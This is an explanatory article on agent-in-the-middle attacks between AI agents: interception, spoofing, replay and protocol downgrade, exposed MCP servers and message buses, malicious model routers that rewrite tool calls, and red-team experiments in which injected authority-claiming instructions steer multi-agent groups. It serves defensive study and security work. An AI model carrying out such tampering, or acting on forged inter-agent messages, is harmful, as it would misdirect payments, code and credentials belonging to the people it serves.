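# Agent-in-the-middle attacks: interception, spoofing, replay and protocol downgrade between AI agents

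## What is an agent-in-the-middle attack?

In an agent-in-the-middle attack, an attacker gets between two AI agents and reads, alters, forges or repeats the messages they exchange, without breaking into either agent. An agent here is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools or other agents. Agents that share a task by exchanging messages form a multi-agent system. The attack developed from the man-in-the-middle attack on ordinary network connections, and most of the defences were first developed for that earlier attack. The main difference is that a language model reads the message and may act on a sentence that a conventional program would reject as malformed.

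### What agents send, and how it travels

Suppose a company uses three agents to buy goods. A planning agent tells a purchasing agent what to order. The purchasing agent chooses a supplier, places the order and sends a payments agent the message "pay supplier 4471 €12,000 for order 881". The payments agent can draw on the company's bank account.

That last message is a task. Agents also send each other results (a price comparison, a block of code), approvals (a manager has cleared this purchase) and credentials, such as a token that lets the receiver log in somewhere on the sender's behalf. Changing a task redirects the work, and changing a result misleads every agent that builds on it. A false approval lets an action go ahead that would otherwise have waited. An attacker who steals a credential may be able to log in directly, without going through the agents.

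In the simplest systems, all the agents run inside one program and send messages through function calls, in which one piece of code passes text to another. Agents on different machines, or in different companies, usually use web APIs, where each agent has an internet address to which the others send requests. Larger systems often add a message bus, a shared service to which agents publish messages and from which others read them. Microsoft's *Message-Driven Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a system in which a client sends a request to an orchestrating agent, directly or through the bus, and the orchestrator splits it into subtasks and sends a command message to each specialist agent. The sender does not wait for an answer, which makes the system easier to extend and more tolerant of faults. It also leaves the receiver with no direct connection to the sender, so the receiver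 must rely on the bus or the message itself to know where a command came from. Real deployments can use a messier mix of channels. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a study of threats to the OpenClaw family of agents, lists email and webhooks (automatic calls from one web service to another) among those in use.

Two standards carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard that agents use to reach tools and data. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes the agent as an MCP client that connects through a uniform interface to an MCP server, which provides the tool. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that agents use to find each other and delegate tasks. They start from an Agent Card, a document that lists an agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. An A2A exchange can run over many turns, and Unit 42, the research arm of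 the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that agents remember recent turns during the exchange.

### Four properties and four attacks

Whether the payment order is safe depends on four properties of the message and its channel.

Confidentiality means that only the intended parties can read the message. If it fails, an eavesdropper learns which supplier the company uses, what it pays and how it numbers its orders. This doesn't move any money by itself, but it shows the eavesdropper what a convincing payment order looks like.

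Integrity is assurance that nobody changed the message after the sender sent it. Without it, an attacker can wait for a genuine order and tamper with it by replacing 4471 with the number of a supplier account that the attacker controls.

Authentication is proof of who sent a message or who is at the other end of a connection. Without it, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a genuine order. The attacker can write one for a purchase that never took place and put the purchasing agent's name on it, which is called spoofing.

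Freshness is assurance that a message is new. In a replay attack, an attacker records the genuine order for €12,000 and sends it again the next day. A dishonest supplier would have an obvious motive to do this. Encryption alone does not prevent a replay, because the attacker can resend the encrypted message without being able to read it. A signature alone does not prevent it either, because an exact copy of a signed message carries a valid signature.

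The fourth attack, the downgrade, removes the protection before the message leaves. Suppose that both agents support an encrypted connection but keep an older, unencrypted mode for partners who need it. The attacker interferes with the opening exchange in which the two settle on a mode, and each concludes that the other supports only the old one. The payment order then crosses an unprotected channel, where the attacker can read it, change it or replace it. (An attacker in the same position can also simply block messages. That stops the company's payments but does not redirect them.)

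### The Dolev–Yao attacker

The usual model of what an attacker on a network can do dates from the early years of public-key encryption. In this system, anyone can look up a user's public key and encrypt a message with it, but only that user holds the private key that decrypts it. The method worked well against people who only listened. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) considers an active saboteur, who can obtain any message on the network, start a conversation with anyone as a legitimate user, impersonate other users, and alter or replay what they send. The saboteur's only limit is being unable to break the encryption.

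In Dolev and Yao's first example, user A encrypts a secret with B's public key and sends it with both users' names unencrypted. B decrypts the secret, encrypts it again with A's key and sends it back. A saboteur, Z, can intercept the first message, replace A's name with Z and pass it on to B. B follows the protocol and replies to the apparent sender, encrypting the secret with Z's key, so Z can read it without breaking any encryption. Dolev and Yao show that putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part prevents this attack, but that adding another layer of encryption to the corrected version makes it vulnerable again. A year earlier, Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) had also warned that a saboteur might read protected messages "without cracking the cryptographic systems in use".

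The textbook *The Modelling and Analysis of Security Protocols* calls this the basic intruder model of virtually all later work. It suits agents well because a designer who plans for it need not guess which router or broker an attacker might control. Two of its original assumptions fit agents less well. The 1983 paper tests only whether the saboteur can learn a secret, but the company in the example would lose far more from a changed or repeated payment than from a disclosed one. Later researchers have used the same attacker model to study changed and repeated messages. The paper also assumes a public directory of keys that nobody can tamper with. Agents often find each other through registries and self-published descriptions, and an attacker who can plant a false entry there has a power that Dolev and Yao ruled out.

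### Where the name comes from, and what it leaves out

He, Lin and colleagues (2025) coined the term "agent-in-the-middle" (AiTM) in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*. Their attacker uses a language-model agent to intercept messages sent to one victim agent. The adversarial agent reads each message, assesses how far its earlier instructions have moved the group towards the attacker's goal, and writes new instructions to the victim based on that assessment. This attacker is much weaker than Dolev and Yao's. It can intercept only the messages sent to that victim and has no access to the other agents, their tools or their databases. It knows the group's task, but not how the agents are connected or which models they use. The attack still produced the attacker's chosen outcome in more than 40 per cent of trials in every configuration tested. The researchers assume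 that the attacker can intercept messages, and cite older work on eavesdropping for how to do it.

Others have since broadened the term. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07*, a security vendor's glossary entry, uses it for a counterfeit MCP address that routes an agent's traffic through the attacker's machines. In the broad sense, the attacker may be a person or a program and may have got between the agents by any route. This sense is more useful to a defender because a signature check works the same way whoever wrote the false message.

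He and colleagues distinguish their attack from two that researchers had already studied. In the first, an attacker takes over the purchasing agent, for instance by rewriting its standing instructions, and has it issue a fraudulent payment order. The second is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions contained in text it reads as data. For example, the purchasing agent visits a supplier's web page to compare prices and follows a hidden instruction to issue a fraudulent order. In both cases, the purchasing agent writes the fraudulent order and the channel delivers it unchanged. In an agent-in-the-middle attack, the purchasing agent writes a correct order, or none, and the attacker interferes with communication between the agents.

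An investigator with trustworthy logs can often tell these cases apart by comparing what the purchasing agent sent with what the payments agent received. The two records agree after a takeover or a web-page injection but differ after tampering. A forged order appears only in the receiver's log, while a replayed order appears once in the sender's log and twice in the receiver's. A downgrade by itself doesn't change any text, so the investigator would have to check the connection settings.

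Agent-in-the-middle attacks and prompt injection can overlap. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) defines prompt injection broadly enough to include malicious instructions in a message payload, so an attacker who inserts a command into the payment order commits both attacks at once. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), which is about tracing an incident to the point where malicious data entered, treats attacks on the communication protocol as outside the application. It holds that indirect prompt injection, the kind planted in a web page, can cause the other problems classed as insecure communication between agents.

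### OWASP's definition

That heading comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of software weaknesses many companies use as checklists. OWASP published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, developed with more than 100 researchers and practitioners, on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The seventh entry, ASI07, is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by the list's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026), gives the release-candidate wording. The cause is a lack of "encryption, authentication, or semantic validation of exchanges between agents", and the results are tampering, replay and the manipulation of agents' goals. Encryption and authentication have been standard security requirements for decades. Semantic validation is a newer requirement that the receiver check what a message asks for, as well as who sent it and whether it arrived intact.

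In *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*, a developer's walkthrough of the entry, Velida gives a fuller account of the scope, which covers agents that coordinate through APIs, message buses and shared memory. Velida places the attacks at four layers. At the transport layer, an attacker reads or injects messages on unencrypted connections. At the routing layer, the attacker misdirects the process by which agents discover each other. At the semantic layer, the attacker rewrites natural-language instructions. At the side-channel layer, timing and traffic patterns reveal what the agents are doing even if their messages stay secret. Velida also lists protocol downgrade as an attack method.

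Velida distinguishes ASI07, which concerns messages in real time, from ASI03, which covers the misuse of credentials and permissions, and ASI06, which covers the corruption of stored knowledge. Shared memory is hard to classify this way, because a note that one agent leaves for another is both a message and stored knowledge. ASI07 also overlaps with ASI04, the supply-chain entry. Sotiropoulos lists Agent Cards that agents accept without strong verification under ASI04, yet his example for ASI07 is an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied description, so that other agents accept it as a peer and send it their coordination messages. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, allows several OWASP codes for one incident, which is probably the only workable approach. It applies ASI07 when "an in-flight message between agents is injected, spoofed, replayed,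 intercepted, or altered."

The definition is clearer than the evidence that came with it. In a post launching the list, OWASP (2025) wrote that "Spoofed inter-agent messages misdirected entire clusters" and added that the ten risks are not theoretical. The post cites an attack on Google's Gemini as an example of memory poisoning and the failure at the coding company Replit as an example of rogue agents, but it identifies no incident behind the misdirected clusters. The fake peer in Sotiropoulos's slides has no victim or date either. Readers can accept ASI07 as a sound description of a possible attack without treating it as evidence that one has occurred.

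### Why free text changes the attack

Ordinary payment software has faced tampering, forgery and replay for decades, but its input is something like a form, with fields for the supplier, amount and order number. An attacker who alters the form can change little besides those values, and a simple rule, such as a cap on payments to new suppliers, limits the loss.

The payments agent reads its request as a sentence, so an attacker can leave every number correct and add a remark that the supplier has changed banks, or that someone has already reviewed this order and the usual check is unnecessary. The language model treats the remark as part of the request. OWASP traces the manipulation of agents' goals to "the lack of separation between data and instructions", and in Sotiropoulos's words, agents "interpret text as intent". Databases had a similar problem, because text typed into a web form could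 run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model takes in both as one stream of text, and there is no equally dependable way to separate them.

How much an attacker can do depends on the message format the designer chose. He and colleagues note that agents in a debate exchange natural language, while a programming agent hands over code. A system could also restrict payment orders to a few fixed fields. The victim's role limits the attacker too, because an agent that only analyses user requirements cannot itself put malicious code into the finished product. The attacker that He and colleagues designed therefore tailors its instructions to the victim's role and relies on the victim's replies to influence the other agents. A signature on those replies would be valid because they do come from a legitimate member of the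 group.

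## Where can an attacker get between two agents?

An attacker can reach the order to pay supplier 4471 in four places: on the network between the purchasing agent and the payments agent, on a message bus that carries the order, at the payments agent's address, or inside a service that decrypts the traffic in transit. Each place requires a different kind of access and lets the attacker do different things.

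| Position | Access the attacker needs | Read messages? | Alter messages? | Delay or drop messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network path | Control of a device or link that the traffic crosses | Only without encryption, or if the client skips the certificate check | Under the same conditions | Yes |
| Open message bus | Any connection to the bus | Yes | Only indirectly, by taking messages and publishing new versions | Sometimes |
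| Open API | The agent's address | No, only the agent's replies to the attacker | No, but the attacker can send new requests | No, short of overloading the agent |
| Decrypting intermediary | Control of the service, as its operator or after a break-in | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The network path

Messages between machines pass through equipment that neither agent controls, such as office routers, a cloud provider's internal network and internet providers' lines. The attacker must control one of these or divert the traffic, for instance by sending a false answer when the purchasing agent looks up the payments agent's internet address. If the connection is unencrypted, the attacker can then read, change, delay or discard any message.

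TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, removes most of these powers. When the purchasing agent connects, the payments agent's server presents a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches that a particular key belongs to a particular internet name. The purchasing agent checks the name and the authority's signature, and the two machines agree on secret keys for the connection. If someone on the path then changes even one byte, the receiver's integrity check fails. They can still see which machines are communicating, when, and roughly how much they send, and can delay or discard traffic.

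This works only if the purchasing agent checks the certificate. Developers sometimes turn the check off while testing and forget to turn it back on. An attacker on the path can then present a certificate they made themselves, set up one encrypted connection with each agent, and rewrite whatever passes between them. The agent also needs to check that the name on the certificate matches the machine it meant to reach, or it would accept a valid certificate that belongs to a different machine. Apache Kafka's *Security Model*, the security documentation of a widely used message broker, recommends that clients compare the names. Kafka clients have done this by default since version 2.0, but the comparison can be turned off.

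There is little evidence on how often agents communicate without encryption. TrendAI's *MCP Security* counted 492 MCP servers that neither encrypted their traffic nor required clients to log in. An attacker would still have to get onto the network path to intercept anything, and an outside scan can't measure how often that happens. Clients that don't check certificates are even harder to count, because scanners contact servers, not clients.

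A password gives little protection on an unencrypted connection. Redis, a data store that many applications also use to pass messages, has optional TLS. Without encryption, according to the Redis documentation, an eavesdropper can read the login command. An attacker who has only listened to the network can then log in to the message bus.

### The message bus

Suppose the purchasing agent publishes its payment orders to a topic called "payments", which the payments agent reads. An attacker has taken over another program on the same bus, one that compiles a weekly spending report. If the bus has no login and no permissions for individual topics, the attacker can read the payments topic, copy the format of the order for €12,000 and publish another order that pays the attacker. The payments agent receives this order on the same topic as every genuine one. Synadia, the company behind the message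 broker NATS, says that on a server without authentication, a rogue program can read every message, publish anywhere and impersonate any other service.

An ordinary client usually cannot edit a message that the bus has already accepted, but it may be able to replace it. Many brokers let several readers share a queue and deliver each message to only one of them. An attacker who joins the payments agent's queue would receive some of its orders, and could discard them or publish altered versions. Some buses also let every client delete data. On an unprotected Redis server, an outsider can erase the whole data set with a single command.

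Kafka, a widely used message broker, by default accepts unencrypted connections without a login and applies no access rules. Its documentation describes this configuration as suitable only for closed test environments. If the operator adds a login, any client that logs in still has full access until the operator also sets up an authoriser, the component that enforces permissions. NATS, another widely used broker, also requires no login by default, according to its *Security* documentation, but operators can limit each user to particular subjects, as NATS calls its topics. In the documentation's example, the broker refuses a user who may publish order messages when she tries to publish an invoice to a billing subject. A similar rule would stop the reporting program from publishing payment orders.

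Redis has safer defaults. Since version 3.2.0, a server with the default configuration and no password answers only programs on its own machine and returns an error to everyone else. The developers added this protected mode because many users were leaving servers open to the internet. Administrators can turn it off, and some people still run Redis open. In 2020, Trend Micro found more than 8,000 Redis servers in the cloud that lacked encryption, a password or both.

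That scan is old and did not separate Redis servers used as message buses from those used as databases or caches, so it gives no estimate of how many agents share an open bus today. Internet scans also miss open buses on internal networks, which are probably more common and which any compromised machine in the company can reach. Kafka and NATS are open by default, but that does not show how many companies leave them that way.

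### An agent's open API

If the payments agent accepts requests at a public address without a login, an attacker can send it a payment order directly, without access to the network path or the bus. The attacker is not strictly in the middle, because they cannot see or stop what the purchasing agent sends, but the result for the payments agent is the same as a spoofed message. If the agent's server also has a tool that runs system commands, the attacker may be able to take control of the machine and everything that passes through it.

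Public agent-to-agent services are still rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, requested an Agent Card from 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310. Login is optional in A2A, so some of these agents may accept requests from anyone. The count covers only agents that the search could find, and it excludes those on private networks, where much of the traffic between a company's own agents would run.

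MCP servers are far more numerous. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* (2025) found 1,862 of them using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. His team checked 119 by hand, and every one listed its tools without a login. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 services by 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had only begun looking on 24 April, so part of the rise may come from wider scanning rather than new servers.

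The Censys probe opened an MCP session with each server and recorded the tools it offered, but never ran one. About 90 servers offered tools with names such as "run_command". Another 128 exposed interfaces for coordinating agents, and nine appeared to process payments. These descriptions are based on the tools' names and do not establish that the tools work. Censys judged that one server, which seemed to publish a company's production keys, was most likely a decoy for attackers.

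Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, give the clearest breakdown by type of login. They gathered 28,715 candidate addresses from Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, and sent each the opening message of an MCP session. Of the 7,973 that replied as live MCP servers, 40.55 per cent exposed their tools without a login. Another 29 per cent relied on a fixed token or API key, and the rest used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account. Two researchers checked 100 randomly chosen servers and found one false positive.

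Zhou and colleagues then examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses and phone numbers. The 40 per cent figure therefore overstates how many valuable systems are open, but a single mistake of this kind can be serious, and a company could expose a payments agent in the same way.

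In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8 per cent of the 414 tested lacked OAuth. That figure does not measure the share that anyone can use, because a server that requires an API key can also lack OAuth. By the same measure, about 70 per cent of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study would count as lacking it. Padilla also found that 41.6 per cent of the 464 servers in one scan had disappeared three days later, so a count of open servers goes out of date within days.

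Scanners that grade each server's safety add little to these counts. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89 per cent of servers as risky, a result the study itself called unreliable. His own scanner put 63 per cent of servers in its lowest risk band.

Scanners have also counted gateways for OpenClaw agents, which people run on their own machines and control through a web page. OpenClaw listens only on the local machine by default, but Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of the control page and found 21,639 instances on the public internet on 31 January 2026. Most of them still asked for a token, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, so strangers could reach these agents but not necessarily command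 them. The security company SecurityScorecard separately found 28,663 addresses with OpenClaw control panels and judged 12,812 of the instances vulnerable to remote takeover, Techzine reported.

A server with a login system can still let strangers in. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that IBM disclosed on 28 October 2026 in Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows. Automatic login was on by default, and an anonymous request to one address returned a full administrator session. A scan that checked only whether the server had a login system could have counted it as protected.

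These figures count the entry points an attacker could try, not actual attacks, and most of the scanners avoided finding out what those entry points led to.

### Services that decrypt the traffic

Many companies put a gateway in front of their agents to check tokens, limit the number of requests and keep logs. The gateway has to read requests to inspect them, so the purchasing agent opens an encrypted connection to the gateway rather than to the payments agent. The gateway decrypts the payment order, inspects it, encrypts it again and sends it to the payments agent over a second connection.

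Suppose an attacker has taken over the gateway and changes 4471 to the number of an account they control. The purchasing agent has checked the gateway's certificate and found it genuine. The payments agent trusts the gateway and receives the order exactly as the gateway sent it, over an encrypted connection. Every check succeeds, so the payments agent sends the money to the attacker's account.

Hop-by-hop encryption fails here because TLS protects each connection separately, and the order crosses two. The integrity check on the second connection shows only that nobody changed the order after the gateway encrypted it. A stronger cipher would not help. Mutual TLS, in which both ends prove their identity, would not help either, because it would only confirm that the payments agent is connected to the gateway. To detect the change, the payments agent needs the purchasing agent to protect the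 message itself, for example by signing it.

The same problem can arise when one agent passes a task to another. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed the A2A specification in *A2ABreak* and found that authentication is strictly hop-by-hop. Each agent proves its identity to the next, but A2A does not carry the original requester's identity along the chain. The last agent knows who handed it the task but has to trust that agent about who first requested it. Lotfi and colleagues show that a malicious agent in the middle could follow every rule of the protocol and still collect credentials that others forward through it.

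A message bus is an intermediary too, even when its operator has configured logins and permissions correctly. Apache Kafka's security depends on a trustworthy operator, because anyone with direct access to a broker machine can read every topic and forge any client's identity. TLS doesn't prevent this because it ends at the broker. Of the options Kafka's documentation lists for encrypting stored data, only having the sender encrypt each message protects the contents from the people who run the broker.

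The best evidence of intermediaries misbehaving comes from resellers of model access. Many agents send their requests through a router, a service that offers many companies' models at one address, often at a lower price, instead of directly to a model provider. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router ends the agent's TLS session and opens another to the provider, so it holds the prompts, replies and credentials in plain text. It can rewrite a tool call, which is the model's structured instruction to the agent. It can also replace the name of a software package with a malicious lookalike's, or wait for a particular keyword before changing anything. The altered instruction is still in the correct format, and the agent never sees the original.

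A router of this kind sits between an agent and its model, but it can still corrupt messages between agents. If the purchasing agent's model replies with an instruction to pay supplier 4471 and the router changes the number, the purchasing agent will write the false order itself. Its log will then match the payments agent's log, so comparing them won't reveal the tampering. The model provider's records would contain the original number, if the provider kept any.

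Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how often this happens. They bought access to 28 routers from online shops, including sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones, about 2 per cent of the total, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen routers used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. The researchers sampled a particular part of the market, so the 2 per cent figure can't be applied to every router or to a company's own gateway.

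Two of the routers altered messages only under certain conditions, so a short test would have missed the tampering. One began after handling 50 requests, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, and the other targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking its user.

Even a well-meaning operator can pass on altered messages. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into the request pipeline of LiteLLM, a popular router, by tricking its software into loading their package instead of the intended one. The code had access to every request and response that affected systems handled. Routers can also forward requests to other routers, and the customer normally sees only the nearest one. Liu and colleagues tested how easily an unsafe relay could join such a chain by setting up weakly protected relays on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses.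 Outsiders found the relays and used them in working routes. The traffic included 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. These sessions exposed 99 credentials, and 401 of the sessions were running without human approval of each command.

Customers have few ways to discover such chains. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites measurements of 39 reseller endpoints that turned out to share stored prompts further upstream, a sign of suppliers that the customer did not know about. A similar doubt applies to some tool servers. When the security company OX examined 15,465 listed MCP servers, as The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports, it found some that were reachable only through consumer tunnels, services that connect a private machine to the internet and may decrypt its traffic on the way. (It also found expired domains, which a stranger could register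 to receive requests meant for the old server.)

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and found no altered code or confirmed injection in 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and setup requests. Four relays returned tool calls in the first round of tests even though the request had disabled them, but none did in the second. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units in which providers measure text) than the official service did for the same request. A relay could produce this surplus by adding hidden instructions or by inflating its bill, and the customer cannot tell which it did.

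These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. If 2 per cent of relays inject code, a sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose relays with English-language sites that took credit cards or PayPal, while Liu and colleagues found most of their routers in a different market. The requests Wu and colleagues sent were single and harmless, so they might not trigger a relay that acts only during a long session or when a valuable credential appears. Their study is a good reason not to assume that a typical reseller tampers with code, but it gives much less assurance about any one reseller.

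### Agents that share one program

Some multi-agent systems give an attacker none of these positions. If the planning, purchasing and payments agents are parts of one program, their messages never leave that program's memory. An attacker who can change them there has already taken over the program and doesn't need to intercept them. Much the same is true of a local MCP server, which an agent starts on its own machine and communicates with without a network connection. Padilla notes that remote networks cannot reach such servers, and Zhou and colleagues place them within the same trust boundary as the program that starts them. The scans of public servers therefore don't apply to a developer's assistant that uses only local tools.

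The exemption ends where the program connects to something outside. Unless the models run on the same machine, each agent's prompts and tool calls travel to a provider, possibly through a router like those that Liu and colleagues tested. If a bus has no password, other programs on the machine can connect to it even if it accepts only local connections, as Redis does by default. Local tools may also become less typical of MCP. According to Zhou and colleagues, Anthropic, which created the protocol, suggests in recent guidance that agents can often handle local tasks without it and presents MCP as the way to reach remote services.

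## How far can altered messages steer a group of agents?

Altering the messages to one agent may not change what the group does, because that agent might ignore a false message or other agents might correct it. The main experiment on this question, published by He and colleagues in July 2025, covered 64 combinations of software, task, layout and goal. In the combination where the attack worked least often, the attacker's chosen outcome appeared in the group's final output in 40.7 per cent of trials. The rate was far higher in most of the others.

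### One victim, four layouts

The groups that He and colleagues built used AutoGen and Camel, two software frameworks for agents that converse with each other. Every agent, including the attacker's, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers connected the agents in four ways. In the chain, three agents work in sequence, and each receives messages only from the one before. The tree has two parents with two children each. The children discuss the problem and report to their parent, and the parents then agree on an answer. In the complete layout, three agents can all message each other. The random layout has four agents, with new connections for each problem. In the complete and random layouts, a separate language model, the judge, reads the discussion and writes the final answer.

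The victim is the second agent or, in the tree, one of the children. The attacker revises its instruction to the victim from round to round and influences the other agents only through the victim's replies.

The groups answered multiple-choice questions in biology and physics from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and solved short programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The attacker tried either to make the group refuse the task or to make it carry out a prescribed behaviour. On the programming problems, the group had to add a function that lists the names of a user's files. On the multiple-choice questions, it had to move its answer four letters along the alphabet, so that B became F. The table gives the attack success rates for the AutoGen groups, in per cent.

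| Goal and task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed behaviour, MMLU biology | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Prescribed behaviour, MMLU physics | 87.6 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 40.8 |
| Prescribed behaviour, HumanEval | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Prescribed behaviour, MBPP | 96.9 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 76.8 |
| Refusal, MMLU biology | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |
| Refusal, MMLU physics | 90.1 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 70.8 |
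| Refusal, HumanEval | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| Refusal, MBPP | 85.9 | 74.1 | 87.8 | 65.8 |

He and colleagues think the other agents accepted the file-listing function so readily because it leaves the solution to the programming problem intact. A changed answer is easier to notice, and outside the chain the attacker succeeded in changing the answer only about half the time. A payment order with the right supplier and amount but one extra request is more like the added function than a changed answer, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to that case.

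The changed letter is a peculiar test, though. MMLU questions offer only the answers A to D, so a program that accepted only those letters would have rejected F. The attacker also did not argue that the group had its biology wrong. The strongest version of the attack accepted the correct answer and presented the new letter as a submission rule. The MMLU figures therefore measure how often agents follow a bogus procedure, and give little evidence on whether an attacker could persuade a group of something false.

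### Chains, discussion and who speaks last

On the biology questions, the attack succeeded more than twice as often in the chain as in the complete layout. In a chain, the third agent receives only the victim's version of the first agent's analysis, with nothing to contradict it. In the complete layout, the third agent has read both the correct analysis and the victim's reply, and can object. The company's agents from the earlier example form a chain, so the payments agent hears only from the purchasing agent and cannot tell that the planning agent asked for something else.

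Discussion gave no such protection to the programming groups. The attacker's function got into slightly more HumanEval solutions in the complete layout than in the chain, and refusals were about as common in both. An agent that knows the right answer can correct a wrong one, but it may see nothing to correct in a request to add a routine-looking function or to refuse a question as too risky.

The victim's place in the speaking order mattered as much as the layout. When He and colleagues moved the attack in the complete layout from the second speaker to the third, the attack's success rate on the biology questions rose from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent. The third speaker comes last, so the other agents have less chance to object before the judge writes the answer. In the tree, the success rate rose from 40.7 to 67.4 per cent when the victim was a parent instead of a child.

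The ranking of layouts is hard to interpret because the 51-point jump in the complete layout is slightly larger than the gap between the chain and the complete layout. The victim in the chain is one step from the final answer, while the victim in the tree is one of four agents at the bottom, so choosing other victims might have changed the ranking. The layouts also differ in size and in which agent writes the final answer.

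### Two simulated software companies

He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems that write software by imitating a company. In MetaGPT, a product manager, an architect, a project manager and an engineer work in turn, and a fifth agent tests the code. When the attack targeted any one of the first four, the attacker's function reached the finished program in 75.7 to 100 per cent of trials. The lowest figures came from attacking the engineer, even though the engineer writes the code. MetaGPT is essentially a chain and has no mechanism for monitoring or correcting its messages.

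ChatDev was much harder to steer. The attack failed every time when the victim was the chief executive or the chief product officer. It succeeded in 45.4 to 55.9 per cent of trials against the chief technology officer and in 60.1 to 69.3 per cent against the programmer. ChatDev divides the work into phases, and in each phase two agents hold a discussion with a fixed goal and output. When they analyse demand, for instance, they may discuss only what form the product should take. A request to add a function doesn't fit that output, so it isn't passed on. The chief technology officer and the programmer take part in the coding phase, where the output is code and can include the extra function.

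This explanation comes from reading ChatDev's implementation. He and colleagues did not test it by removing the restrictions and repeating the attack. They also did not try a goal that suits the early phases, such as steering the group towards the wrong kind of product. Their result shows that an attacker could not plant code through the chief executive or the product officer, but those roles might still be useful to an attacker with a different goal.

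### What the figures depend on

The experiment gave the attacker control of the victim's incoming messages from the start, and none of the channels had encryption or signatures. The percentages therefore show how often a group goes wrong once tampering has succeeded. If the victim's software had checked a signature from the sender, it would have discarded the altered message before the model read it. Research on agent security is often weak on real-world applicability. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) scored 85 papers from 0 to 5 on four qualities. Real-world applicability had the lowest average, 2.9, compared with 4.1 for the clarity of the threat models.

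There is also no baseline. Runs without an attacker would probably have added little, because a group would hardly ever produce the file-listing function or the answer F by itself. A simpler attacker who sends the same instruction every time would be a more useful comparison. In the chain, as He and colleagues describe it, the problem passes along the line once, so the attacker has no earlier instruction to revise. Yet the chain produced some of the highest success rates, so revising the instruction from round to round may contribute less than the design of the attack suggests.

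Persuasive wording contributed a great deal to the attack's success. He et al. wrote three versions of the attacker's instructions. The main results use the most persuasive one, in which the attacker claims a manager's authority and calls the demand compulsory. With the least persuasive version, the attack's success rate on the biology questions fell from 43.9 to 13.6 per cent in the complete layout and from 40.7 to 19.5 per cent in the tree. Attacks meant to provoke refusals still succeeded 74.1 and 79.8 per cent of the time, respectively.

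Some of the published figures contradict each other. For the biology questions, the main results list the Camel groups at 48.7 per cent in the tree and 68.2 per cent in the complete layout, but the tests of position and persuasion swap the two numbers. The AutoGen figures are more dependable, although the HumanEval result for the tree appears as both 90.4 and 97.4 per cent. The comparison of attacking models lists 43.9 per cent for an attacker running the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the main results list that number for GPT-4o. He and colleagues report that stronger attacking models do better, which is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

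### Does the attack work on newer models?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have improved greatly since. No code from the original experiment was public, so Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, rebuilt the attack from its published description to test their own defence. They ran it on Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model from 2026, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In undefended AutoGen groups, the attack succeeded on every programming problem in all four layouts. Against MetaGPT, it succeeded on 90 per cent of HumanEval problems and all the MBPP problems. Camel groups resisted better, with success rates of 16.4 to 59.1 per cent on the same two collections, compared with at least 73.1 per cent in the original experiment.

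The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. Lun and colleagues' attacker copies the format of each message it intercepts, because cruder alterations often crash the receiving program instead of misleading it. They also count any output the manipulation made incorrect, whereas He and colleagues looked for one prescribed result. Lun and colleagues advise treating their absolute figures as indicative. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier repeat, used agents running Llama 3.1 70B and produced the prescribed behaviour in 47.6 to 81.8 per cent of trials.

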